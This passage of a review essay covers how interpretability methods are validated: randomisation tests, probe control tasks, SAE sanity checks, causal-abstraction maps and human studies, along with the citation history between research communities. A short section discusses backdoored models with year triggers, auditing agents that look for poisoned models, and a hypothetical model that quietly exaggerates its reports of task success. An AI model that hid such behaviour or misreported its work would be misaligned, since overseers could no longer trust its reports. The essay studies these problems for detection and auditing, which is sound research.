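| GradCAM, which marks regions using the gradient at the last convolutional layer | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the previous two | Almost no change |
| Gradient times input, and integrated gradients | The outline of the object remained, but the signs changed |

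The methods that failed gave maps much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using a network. People had found these maps convincing because they expected a bird classifier to use the edges of the bird.

Whether integrated gradients responds to randomising a network's weights depends partly on whether the gradients are multiplied by the input. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 5 and 5, and the trained network's gradients are 2, 1, 3 and 1. Multiplying the two gives 0, 0, 15 and 5. With random weights, the gradients might be −1, 2, −2 and 4, which gives 0, 0, −10 and 20. A map that shows only the size of these values highlights the same two pixels in both cases, because the dark pixels get zero whatever the weights are. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the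 multiplication, integrated gradients responded to randomisation, as did every other method tested that does not modify the gradients during backpropagation. According to the paper, the result also depends on how the researcher draws the random weights.

A method that fails this test is unsuitable for finding faults in a model, but passing is only weak evidence that a method works. The plain gradient passes, even though it can be zero for an input that matters.

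### Probes that learn the task themselves

Probes have a related weakness, because researchers train them. If a probe labels nouns and verbs correctly from a model's activations, the model may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have memorised which words are usually nouns. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019) gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. "Dog" might get tag 17 wherever it appears. Because the tags are random, language models don't learn to represent them, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The results below are for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

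| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate, but the large one could have got most of its score by memorising. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help. Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. A linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective on the second, at 31.4. Accuracy may be higher on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

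Judging a probe by the control task assumes that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where this seems wrong. A probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested it was the most selective. Random tags are easier to learn when the model's activations clearly identify each word, so the control task score depends on the model as well as the probe.

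Control tasks are now common in MI, and Barez and colleagues cover them in a section of their survey. Researchers adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 probes trained on the real labels beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

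### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs have no labels to memorise, so it is less obvious how they could go wrong in the same way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each one from texts where it was active. They then gave Llama passages with certain words marked, and had it use the description to judge whether the feature was active on those words.

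For the largest models, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores fell to roughly chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared. In the smallest models, descriptions from random networks scored lower, in line with an earlier study of one-layer transformers by researchers at Anthropic.

The likely reason is that a random network still gives every word its own pattern of activations. An SAE can find a direction for "Tuesday" in such a network, and "active on the word Tuesday" is then a correct description. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks were mostly active on one or a few words at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. The descriptions were correct, but a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has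 found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend reporting scores for a randomised network alongside those for the trained one and measuring how abstract the features are.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version they froze the dictionary at random directions and trained only the rest. In another, they froze the encoder, which decides when each feature is active. In a third, they let each dictionary direction move, but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. On activations from real language models, the constrained SAEs came close to fully trained ones:

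| Measure | Constrained SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Calling the third version "random" is a little misleading. A limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its starting direction. An SAE with tens of thousands of such directions can learn quite a lot. The results still show that the learning prevented by the constraint hardly improves scores on these four measures.

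Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one found only 3. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. The spark condition from the section on concepts suggests that these data determine the directions, since any 100 random vectors in 100 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, and TopK's success confirms it. The other designs failed because of how they train. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts in real text are, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An auditor using SAEs to look for a rare behaviour may therefore miss it.

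### Causal tests with a flexible map

Researchers often turn to causal tests because probes and SAEs can find information that a model never uses. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for its variables inside the network. For example, one algorithm for completing "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" has a variable for whether the giver is the first or second person named, and outputs the other name. If we copy that variable's value from a sentence in which the giver is named first, the algorithm outputs "Kristi" instead of "Juana". The researcher makes the matching swap in the network's activations and checks whether the network's answer changes in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree.

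To make the swap, the researcher needs a map from activations to variables, and usually trains one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be as complicated as we like, almost any network matches almost any algorithm perfectly. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network gives the right answers. Under these conditions, the network only has to pass information along, because a complicated enough map can perform the algorithm itself. The map can identify the input from its activations, compute the variable's value, and produce new activations that lead to the required output.

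The proof allows a map that amounts to a lookup table, which might fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and tested them on held-out examples. With a small neural network as the map, they reached 100% accuracy on the name task in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a simpler problem, whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, accuracy was over 80% in a small random network. Linear maps, which most studies use, approached perfect accuracy on the name task only in a fully trained model.

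This is the same problem as the memorising probe, but in a causal experiment. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids it, but assumes that networks store their variables linearly, and there is good evidence that some variables are not stored that way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. A practical safeguard is to train the same map on a randomised copy of the network and report both accuracies.

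### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis, which tested many spots in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some whose activity was significantly related to the task. At the usual threshold of 5%, 10,000 tests of noise give about 500 false positives.

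*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, after randomising all of its weights. The paper fed the random model 300 film reviews and tested whether its activations correlated with whether each review was positive. Several correlations were significant, and a probe trained on the activations did better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe would still beat chance, because even a random network's activations preserve which words a review contains, so chance is too weak a baseline for the probe.

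The paper's alternative is to randomise the network B times, apply the same method to each copy, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random copies match the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them matches it. Three probing experiments with 100 copies each show how much the comparison matters:

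| Information sought | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer did much better than guessing | No layer was significantly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Probes did well, best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia-160M) | Even the word embeddings did much better than guessing | The final layers were significantly better |

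For place names, the random copies kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison isolates what the later layers add. For film reviews, the trained model's advantage grew in later layers and the experiment used only 1,000 sentences, so the result doesn't mean that BERT represents nothing about sentiment. But a paper that reported only the comparison with guessing would have credited the model's training with information that a random network also passes on.

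Randomising every weight is a crude comparison. The paper also lists comparisons for narrower questions, such as randomising one block of layers or using a half-trained version of the model. Several of these need no retraining and little extra computation.

### Too little evidence and too many causes

A method can pass the randomisation test and still return one of many explanations that fit equally well. Such an explanation is not identifiable, and "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" distinguishes two reasons why. In underspecification, the evidence is too weak to choose among the allowed explanations, as when many different probes fit the same activations. The remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example only linear ones. In overdetermination, the network contains several causes, each sufficient for the behaviour, and restricting the explanations doesn't help.

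The paper's example of overdetermination is a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. If we set B to zero, the output still equals X, so A alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. B alone is too, as are both together. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no general rule can break it because the two parts are interchangeable. We can tell the three circuits apart by forcing one part to 1 when X is 0, which makes the output 1. If we force A, the circuit with only B still predicts 0, and the circuit with only A makes the same mistake if we force B. Only the circuit with both parts predicts every result.

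Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations fit some real networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute the "exclusive or" of two inputs. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They found an average of 536 ways to read each of these circuits as a combination of logic gates, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two algorithms for the task, and 159 ways of locating these algorithms in the network passed every interchange test.

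A single unit can have more than one interpretation because its activations are continuous. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If we count any activation above 0.3 as "on", the unit computes "or". If we set the threshold at 0.7, it computes "and". Later units can rule out some of these interpretations, but sometimes more than one remains.

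The number of explanations rose quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

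These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. In one network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, four formulas fit. Two of them use the same pair of units and differ only in whether a high activation means "both inputs are 1" or "not both inputs are 1". Other explanations differ in which of two units they use, when both carry the same information. A researcher could report such cases as one explanation with a note about redundancy. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks, but only in ones that happened to compute a logic gate, so those circuits describe something real.

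Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but we can check whether the usual methods keep finding the same one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on standard tasks, such as predicting "Mary" in the sentence about John and Mary. They resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They also reworded the prompts, changed how they corrupted them, and varied settings such as whether to average the scores or take their median. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 60 in common, score 60/140, or 0.43.

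The circuits changed a great deal under nearly all of these variations, partly because a component's exact effect differs widely between prompts, even within one task. The faster gradient estimates also add errors of their own. This instability is a different problem from overdetermination, because more prompts would make the average steadier, but no number of prompts would let us decide between A and B in the example above. The paper recommends routinely resampling the prompts and reporting how much the circuit changes.

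### Whether one explanation is enough

A pragmatic reply is that explanations need not be unique. If a circuit predicts what the model will do and lets us change that behaviour, we can use it even if another circuit would work equally well. "Everything, Everywhere, All at Once" discusses a similar dispute. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching a direction in activation space can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, which gives a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the explanation still allowed prediction and control.

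The reply works for the purposes that a researcher has tested. In the example with two pathways, suppose the output is a harmful behaviour that an engineer wants to remove. The circuit with only A predicts the behaviour on every input, but removing A leaves the behaviour intact because B still produces it. An engineer who only wanted to detect the behaviour could monitor either pathway, but removing it requires knowing about both. The intended use therefore determines which extra experiments matter, and a pragmatic researcher still needs to run those.

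*Evaluating Explanations* describes a real dispute of this sort, in which two groups, in 2023 and 2024, gave inconsistent accounts of how a network performs the same algorithmic task, each with apparently sound evidence. It proposes choosing between rival explanations by standards from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity, success on new data and how hard it is to adjust the explanation to fit any result. Success on new data is the most useful of these for safety, because testing for it can reveal that a circuit leaves out half of the mechanism.

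### Experiments with people

XAI researchers have also often tested explanations on people, partly because the field's intended users are doctors, loan officers and others with decisions to make.

One common experiment tests whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran it with 32 undergraduates and collected more than 2,100 answers. The students saw a model's predictions on some examples and guessed its predictions on new ones, then guessed again after studying explanations of the first set. They did not see explanations of the new cases, since these could give the answer away. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation on text and on tables of data. LIME improved the students' predictions on tables by about 11 percentage points, and explanations that compared a case with typical examples helped them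 predict how a changed input would change the output. There was little clear evidence of any other improvement.

People can be good at predicting a model's output and still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw the model's inputs and weights, while others saw only its predictions. People who saw the weights of a two-input model were better at predicting its output. But people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

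Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong answers, which researchers call over-reliance. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people, who judged whether reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school entrance test. They received advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made the joint decisions no more accurate than showing the advice with the system's confidence, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

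In the experiments closest to an alignment audit, researchers plant a fault and test whether people find it. In Kim and colleagues' caption test, described earlier, people with saliency maps barely beat guessing. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to decide whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for sale. Some of the classifiers were defective; for example, some had learned the background instead of the dog. People mostly failed to identify the defective ones from the attribution maps, and relied on whether the predicted breed looked right. The maps did reveal the reliance on backgrounds, so at least in that case people had the evidence but did not use it.

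In a later paper, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues found that attributions, concept vectors and rankings of training examples were all unreliable when the user did not know which false cue to look for. These methods did worst on cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a false cue in models that did not use it. An auditor looking for an unknown fault in a language model has the same problem as these users.

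Most of the people in these studies were students or online workers with a few minutes of training, and most of the explanations were heatmaps or highlighted words. An expert who spends a month on one circuit may do much better. But the studies give reason not to assume that an explanation is useful, even if it is faithful.

### When AI systems read the explanations

AI systems now write many explanations and are often the first to read them. Heap and colleagues' scoring method works like the prediction experiment, but with a language model in place of the students, and it can cover thousands of features in the time a person would need for a few. A language model could also read an explanation with hundreds of interacting parts, while "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful.

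But a language model's results can mislead us more easily than those of human readers. The model may predict the right answer from general knowledge, without using the explanation. The students' first round of guesses measured this for people. For a language model, we can measure it by testing the model with no explanation, and again with the explanation of a different feature. If the same model writes the descriptions and grades them, it may also interpret its own vague wording more accurately than any other reader would. Using a different model as the grader would reduce this problem, though models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes.

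The evidence from people remains relevant even if an AI agent does all the analysis, because someone still has to decide whether to release the model. That person will read the agent's summary, which combines a recommendation with an explanation, as in the experiment on over-reliance. Researchers could repeat that experiment by giving engineers audit reports, some of which are deliberately wrong, and measuring how often the engineers notice the errors.

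Agents that audit models also need a dead-salmon test, in which there is nothing to find. Goworek and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra which of two small language models was poisoned. One of them always was, so the test could not measure how often Astra would report poison in a clean model. Researchers could measure this by giving the agent a number of clean models, without telling it they are clean, and counting the faults it reports.

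## What was found twice and what goes uncited

Language-processing researchers learned early that a weak method can appear to work on a random network. By 2019, several of them had reported that probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Heap and colleagues published their comparison of SAEs on random and trained transformers in 2025. Critics cite repetitions like this as evidence that alignment-focused researchers neglect outside work. Some of their examples support that criticism, but in others the later researchers had cited the earlier ones, or the two results differ more than a short description suggests.

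### Superposition, entanglement and word senses

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described neurons in a vision network that respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They called these neurons polysemantic and blamed superposition, in which a network spreads one feature over many neurons. Similar vocabulary had appeared in 2016, when Sanjeev Arora and colleagues studied the vectors that represent words with several meanings. They found that such a vector is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per meaning. With made-up weights, the one for "bank" might be

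v(bank) ≈ 0.8 v(money) + 0.6 v(river).

Arora and colleagues also used the term superposition, for the way a word's vector combines the word's different meanings. They used sparse coding to recover those meanings from about 2,000 directions shared across words. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) apply much the same idea to a network's activations. Simon Thorpe had already explained in 1989 how a group of units can represent more concepts than it has units.

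Critics also cite a larger literature on "entangled" representations, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in 2012. A representation is entangled if its units mix the underlying factors, such as an object's size a and its angle b. Suppose one neuron's activation is a + b and another's is a − b. Both neurons respond to both factors, so both are polysemantic, but half the sum of the two activations gives a exactly. Superposition is a harder problem. If a network stores three independent features in two neurons, weighted sums of the activations cannot recover all three exactly. Disentanglement researchers were therefore already studying polysemantic neurons, but superposition is much closer to what Arora and Thorpe described than to entanglement.

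Olah and colleagues' 2020 article briefly mentioned the disentanglement literature, without citing any particular paper, and remarked that it tended to focus on known features in generative models. They knew of the work and set it aside, though for a weak reason. Critics reply that some of the papers did not study generative models, and that a classifier can use the features a generative model has learned. The overlap with Arora's work looks more like a rediscovery, but the shared vocabulary makes it hard to be sure that the later researchers reached the idea independently.

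In 2022 Nelson Elhage, Olah and colleagues added to the earlier findings by training tiny networks on artificial features and showing that the networks store more features than they have dimensions when each feature is rarely active. They also discussed earlier research much more thoroughly than the 2020 article had.

Reading the disentanglement literature sooner might still have helped. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can disentangle factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about the model and the data. SAEs do make such assumptions (that features are sparse and combine linearly), but different training runs find different features, which became a prominent concern only in 2025.

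A smaller complaint from critics is that Elhage and colleagues said little about earlier methods of making neurons compete when they introduced the softmax linear unit in 2022. To make neurons easier to interpret, the unit lets strong activations in a layer suppress weak ones. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, already used a form of competition between neurons. The algorithms differ, however, so the unit is a new form of an old idea rather than a strict rediscovery.

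### Who invented activation patching

Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching to a paper from the same year, in which Kevin Meng and colleagues located and edited facts in GPT models. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Jesse Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias. For example, they took a prompt about a nurse, replaced the activations of a neuron or attention head with those from the same prompt about a man, and measured how much the model's preference between "he" and "she" changed. Atticus Geiger and colleagues used it to test whether a model that judges if one sentence follows from another had learned the corresponding relations between words.

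This was a mistake about credit rather than a rediscovery, because Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both the gender-bias paper and the 2022 paper on facts, and so the technique passed directly from one project to the next. The alignment-focused community then adopted it, and has since used it to find whole circuits and developed the faster gradient approximations.

Some of the theory behind activation patching may have been lost as the method spread. Vig's group took its approach from causal mediation analysis, which distinguishes an input's direct effect on the outcome from its effect through an intermediate part. Geiger's group was developing causal abstraction. A newcomer who started with the 2022 paper could learn how to patch activations without learning either framework. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022.

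Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, is a more debatable case. It tests a proposed mechanism by replacing activations with ones from other inputs that the proposal treats as equivalent, then checking that the model behaves the same way. Geiger's interchange interventions also include swaps that should change the answer, to test whether it changes as predicted. The two methods share a purpose and have similar designs, and some readers complained that safety researchers had not engaged deeply with Geiger's papers. But the methods are different algorithms, and neither group showed that one reduces to the other.

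### Probes and steering vectors

The loudest complaints about repeated or uncited work concern probing. Barez and colleagues trace its popularity to a series of papers that began in 2015. In 2023 the language-processing researcher Jacob Andreas joked on social media that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on reading and controlling a model's representations, but objected that it ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote several other posts of this kind, which are good evidence of frustration, but most are too short to show which result someone had repeated.

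A better test case is contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022. It looks for what a model represents as true, without using labels. Each question appears in two versions, one answered "yes" and one answered "no", and a probe gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋. Training minimises

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

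Critics say that the method is a probe under a new name, that others had already trained probes without ordinary labels, and that the paper barely discusses the probing literature. The first criticism undersells the method, because Burns and colleagues designed the loss for overseeing a model that may know more than the people labelling its answers, a problem most probing researchers did not have. The missing literature matters more, because probing researchers had spent years working out how to tell whether a probe has found the intended property. The method needs such checks, since any property that holds for exactly one version in each pair would satisfy the loss as well as truth does.

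The history of steering is less damning, because the alignment-focused community absorbed earlier work and improved on it. In 2013, word2vec popularised arithmetic with word vectors, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which lands near "queen". In 2019, Anthony Bau and colleagues controlled translations by changing individual neurons, and in 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from language models. When Alexander Turner and colleagues published their method in 2023, they presented it as a simpler alternative to steering vectors that earlier researchers had learned by optimisation. Their method needs only the difference between a model's activations on two prompts.

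Ideas have also moved from the alignment community to academic research. The logit lens, which reads a model's provisional prediction from its middle layers, first appeared on the Alignment Forum in 2020, and academic researchers later developed it further. Language-processing researchers had described attention heads with predictable patterns before Anthropic's work on induction heads. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Anthropic's work added an account of how pairs of heads interact, which excited the older community.

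### Is deception just a trojan?

Some critics argue that detecting deception is nearly the same technical problem as detecting trojans, hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. Hubinger and colleagues' code-writing model has such a trigger, since changing the year in the prompt changes what it does. If all deceptive models worked this way, the security literature on trojans would already offer many of the tools that alignment researchers need.

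The main objection is that deception need not involve a trigger or a sudden change in behaviour. If a model slightly exaggerates its success every time it reports on a task, a search for triggers would find nothing, because there is no normal behaviour to compare with. Whether the reports are deceptive depends on what the model represents about its own performance and why it writes what it does, since an honest but overconfident model could produce identical text. Research on trojans is therefore useful for one important kind of deception and much less useful for others. The critics also concede that many alignment researchers understand the connection and already do good work on trojans, so the example of trojans is weak evidence of neglect.

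Restating an old problem in new terms can be valuable, as when the idea of superposition led to the experiments on tiny networks. Others object to the whole complaint on these grounds, but a researcher can reframe a problem and still cite the people who framed it first.

### What the field's reviews cite

Individual cases are easy to cherry-pick, so it helps to look at the field's own reviews. A 2022 survey by Tilman Räuker and colleagues of methods for interpreting the inside of networks has 21 subsections. Only one is about circuits, and only four draw heavily on work by AI safety researchers. These counts don't measure quality, but they show how much other research was available.

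The reference list of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives a fuller picture of what the community reads. The review's 29 authors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research. The table compares this list with a selection of outside works, most of them mentioned in earlier sections.

| Tradition | Cited | Not cited |
|---|---|---|
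| Axiomatic attribution | Shapley's 1953 paper, SHAP, integrated gradients | Layer-wise relevance propagation, the Shanghai group's work on interactions |
| Concept-based XAI | TCAV, concept bottleneck models | ACE, CRAFT |
| Symbolic extraction | RASP | Towell and Shavlik (1993), Giles and Omlin's automata, Craven and Shavlik (1996) |
| Logic-based explanation | None found | Marques-Silva and colleagues |
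| Neuroscience | Mante and colleagues (2013), Rigotti and colleagues (2013) | Olshausen and Field (1996), Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2008), Jonas and Kording (2017) |
| Language processing and representation learning | Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, Vig and colleagues (2020), Geiger and colleagues (2020) | Bengio and colleagues (2012), Arora and colleagues (2016) |

The list also includes Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 sanity checks for saliency maps, so alignment researchers do not ignore XAI altogether. They cite its best-known methods and some specialised ones, such as a 2020 method that assigns Shapley values to neurons. The gaps are mostly in older symbolic work and in logic. The selection was hand-picked, so the proportion cited means little.

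The list also includes later papers that build on some of the missing works. Olshausen's 1996 paper is absent, but the list has a 2021 paper he co-wrote that applies dictionary learning to transformers. Personal connections explain some of the citations too, since Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the TCAV paper, and Atticus Geiger are among the review's co-authors.

A citation may show only that someone knows a work exists. Sharkey and colleagues mention SHAP and integrated gradients mainly as examples of an earlier stage of interpretability, when researchers asked why a model made one particular decision. They do give a reason for moving on from matrix factorisation, which is that it cannot find more directions than the activations have dimensions. That limitation is serious if superposition is real, so matrix factorisation is a clear case of a method that was considered and set aside.

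The most telling gap concerns a question the review itself raises, which is how to develop attribution methods that capture "higher-order effects", meaning effects that a linear approximation misses. Interactions between inputs are one such effect, and the Shanghai group had been publishing methods for measuring them for years. Those methods have the serious weaknesses described earlier, but a researcher who took up the question from this review would not learn from it that these methods exist. The review is better on the related question of how to perturb a model without giving it unrealistic inputs, because its references include statistical work on that problem.

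Sharkey and colleagues describe their review as forward-looking, and a list of open problems needs fewer papers from the 1990s than a history does. The more recent survey by Barez and colleagues includes a history that fills several of the gaps. It credits automaton extraction and sparse coding as forerunners, and it describes how Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis in 1991 to follow a recurrent network's hidden states as it processed a sentence. The survey treats such work as part of MI's own past, even though the name came much later.

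Outside methods still get little room in the survey. Concept-based approaches and input attribution get about a page each in a main text of more than 100 pages, and causal abstraction has a heading only in a mathematical appendix. Several outside concerns have their own headings in the main text, including control tasks for probes, matrix factorisation and whether SAE features are identifiable. Their inclusion may reflect who wrote the survey as much as any change in the community. Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the critique of MI's reading habits, also co-wrote the survey, and Bengio is a senior adviser.

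### Isolation within the other fields

Outside communities also overlook one another. Jacovi found that the fields that publish on XAI seldom interact. Even within concept-based XAI, ACE, ICE and CRAFT all appeared before Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed how closely the three methods were related.

Language-processing researchers have also repeated earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that word2vec made certain methods for interpreting word vectors famous in 2013, but that these methods had already appeared in research on word meaning between 2009 and 2012. The earlier researchers built their vectors by factorising matrices, and in 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that word2vec implicitly does this too.

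Repeated findings therefore don't show that alignment-focused researchers are unusually insular. To show that, critics would have to compare how often each community cites the others when they work on the same problem, not just list one community's oversights.

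## Why outside work is missed

The alignment-focused community cites SHAP, integrated gradients and TCAV, but rarely the older research on automata, and almost nothing from logic-based explanation. A good explanation of why it misses outside work has to account for this uneven pattern, which a general lack of curiosity would not. Critics have proposed about half a dozen causes, most of which concern how the community formed. Its members also set some methods aside deliberately, for reasons that do not all still apply.

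### How the communities split

Language-processing researchers began publishing analyses of what networks learn about grammar around 2016. By 2020 they had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, and their own track at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Other machine-learning researchers paid far more attention to images. According to a count cited by Saphra and Wiegreffe, over three times as many papers at the 2020 ICML conference referred to the main computer vision conference as to any ACL conference.

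Mechanistic interpretability (MI) started in computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began a series of articles on circuits in an image classifier, and Olah used "mechanistic" to distinguish this work from those maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new and important in vision. In 2021 some of the same researchers, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models and compared their aim to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. But language-processing researchers had borrowed saliency methods only occasionally and already used probes, attention maps and experiments on single neurons, so MI continued existing work in that field.

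Meanwhile, the word "mechanistic" acquired the four meanings that Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish:

| Meaning | What counts as MI | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Explanations of how internal representations cause the output | A probe that shows only that information is present |
| Broad technical | Any study of a network's activations or weights | Tests that use only inputs and outputs |
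| Narrow cultural | Anything the MI community produces | The same experiment by a language-processing researcher |
| Broad cultural | All research on interpreting AI models | Nothing in the field |

Some researchers want an even stricter definition of mechanistic interpretability (MI), under which an explanation must cover the whole causal path from input to output. The usual account of induction heads would not qualify, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises that a sequence is repeating. Most people now use the term more loosely. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda wrote that MI "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. Nanda counted activation patching as MI, but not the paper on editing facts that, according to the guide, introduced the technique.

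The disagreement became public in 2023, when MI researchers started submitting to academic conferences and language-processing researchers complained about missing citations. To bring the groups together, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, invited MI researchers to submit their work, and the workshop held a panel on the divide. Nanda conceded that the MI community's new interest in peer review did not yet extend to specialised language-processing venues. ACL's policy on preprints had discouraged submissions, but ACL has since changed it.

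### The causes critics propose

Until mid-2023, most MI research appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some alignment researchers opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. This better explains why outsiders missed MI research than why MI researchers missed outside work, since people who wrote on forums could still read conference papers. Forum posts do lack reviewers who can insist on a missing citation, although readers sometimes point out earlier work in the comments. The workshops were not entirely closed to outsiders either. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2023 meeting at MIT as an example of an invitation-only workshop, but they also report that established language-processing researchers spoke there. MI researchers still missed some outside work after they moved to conferences.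 For example, Sharkey and colleagues apparently cited no work on logic-based explanation in 2025.

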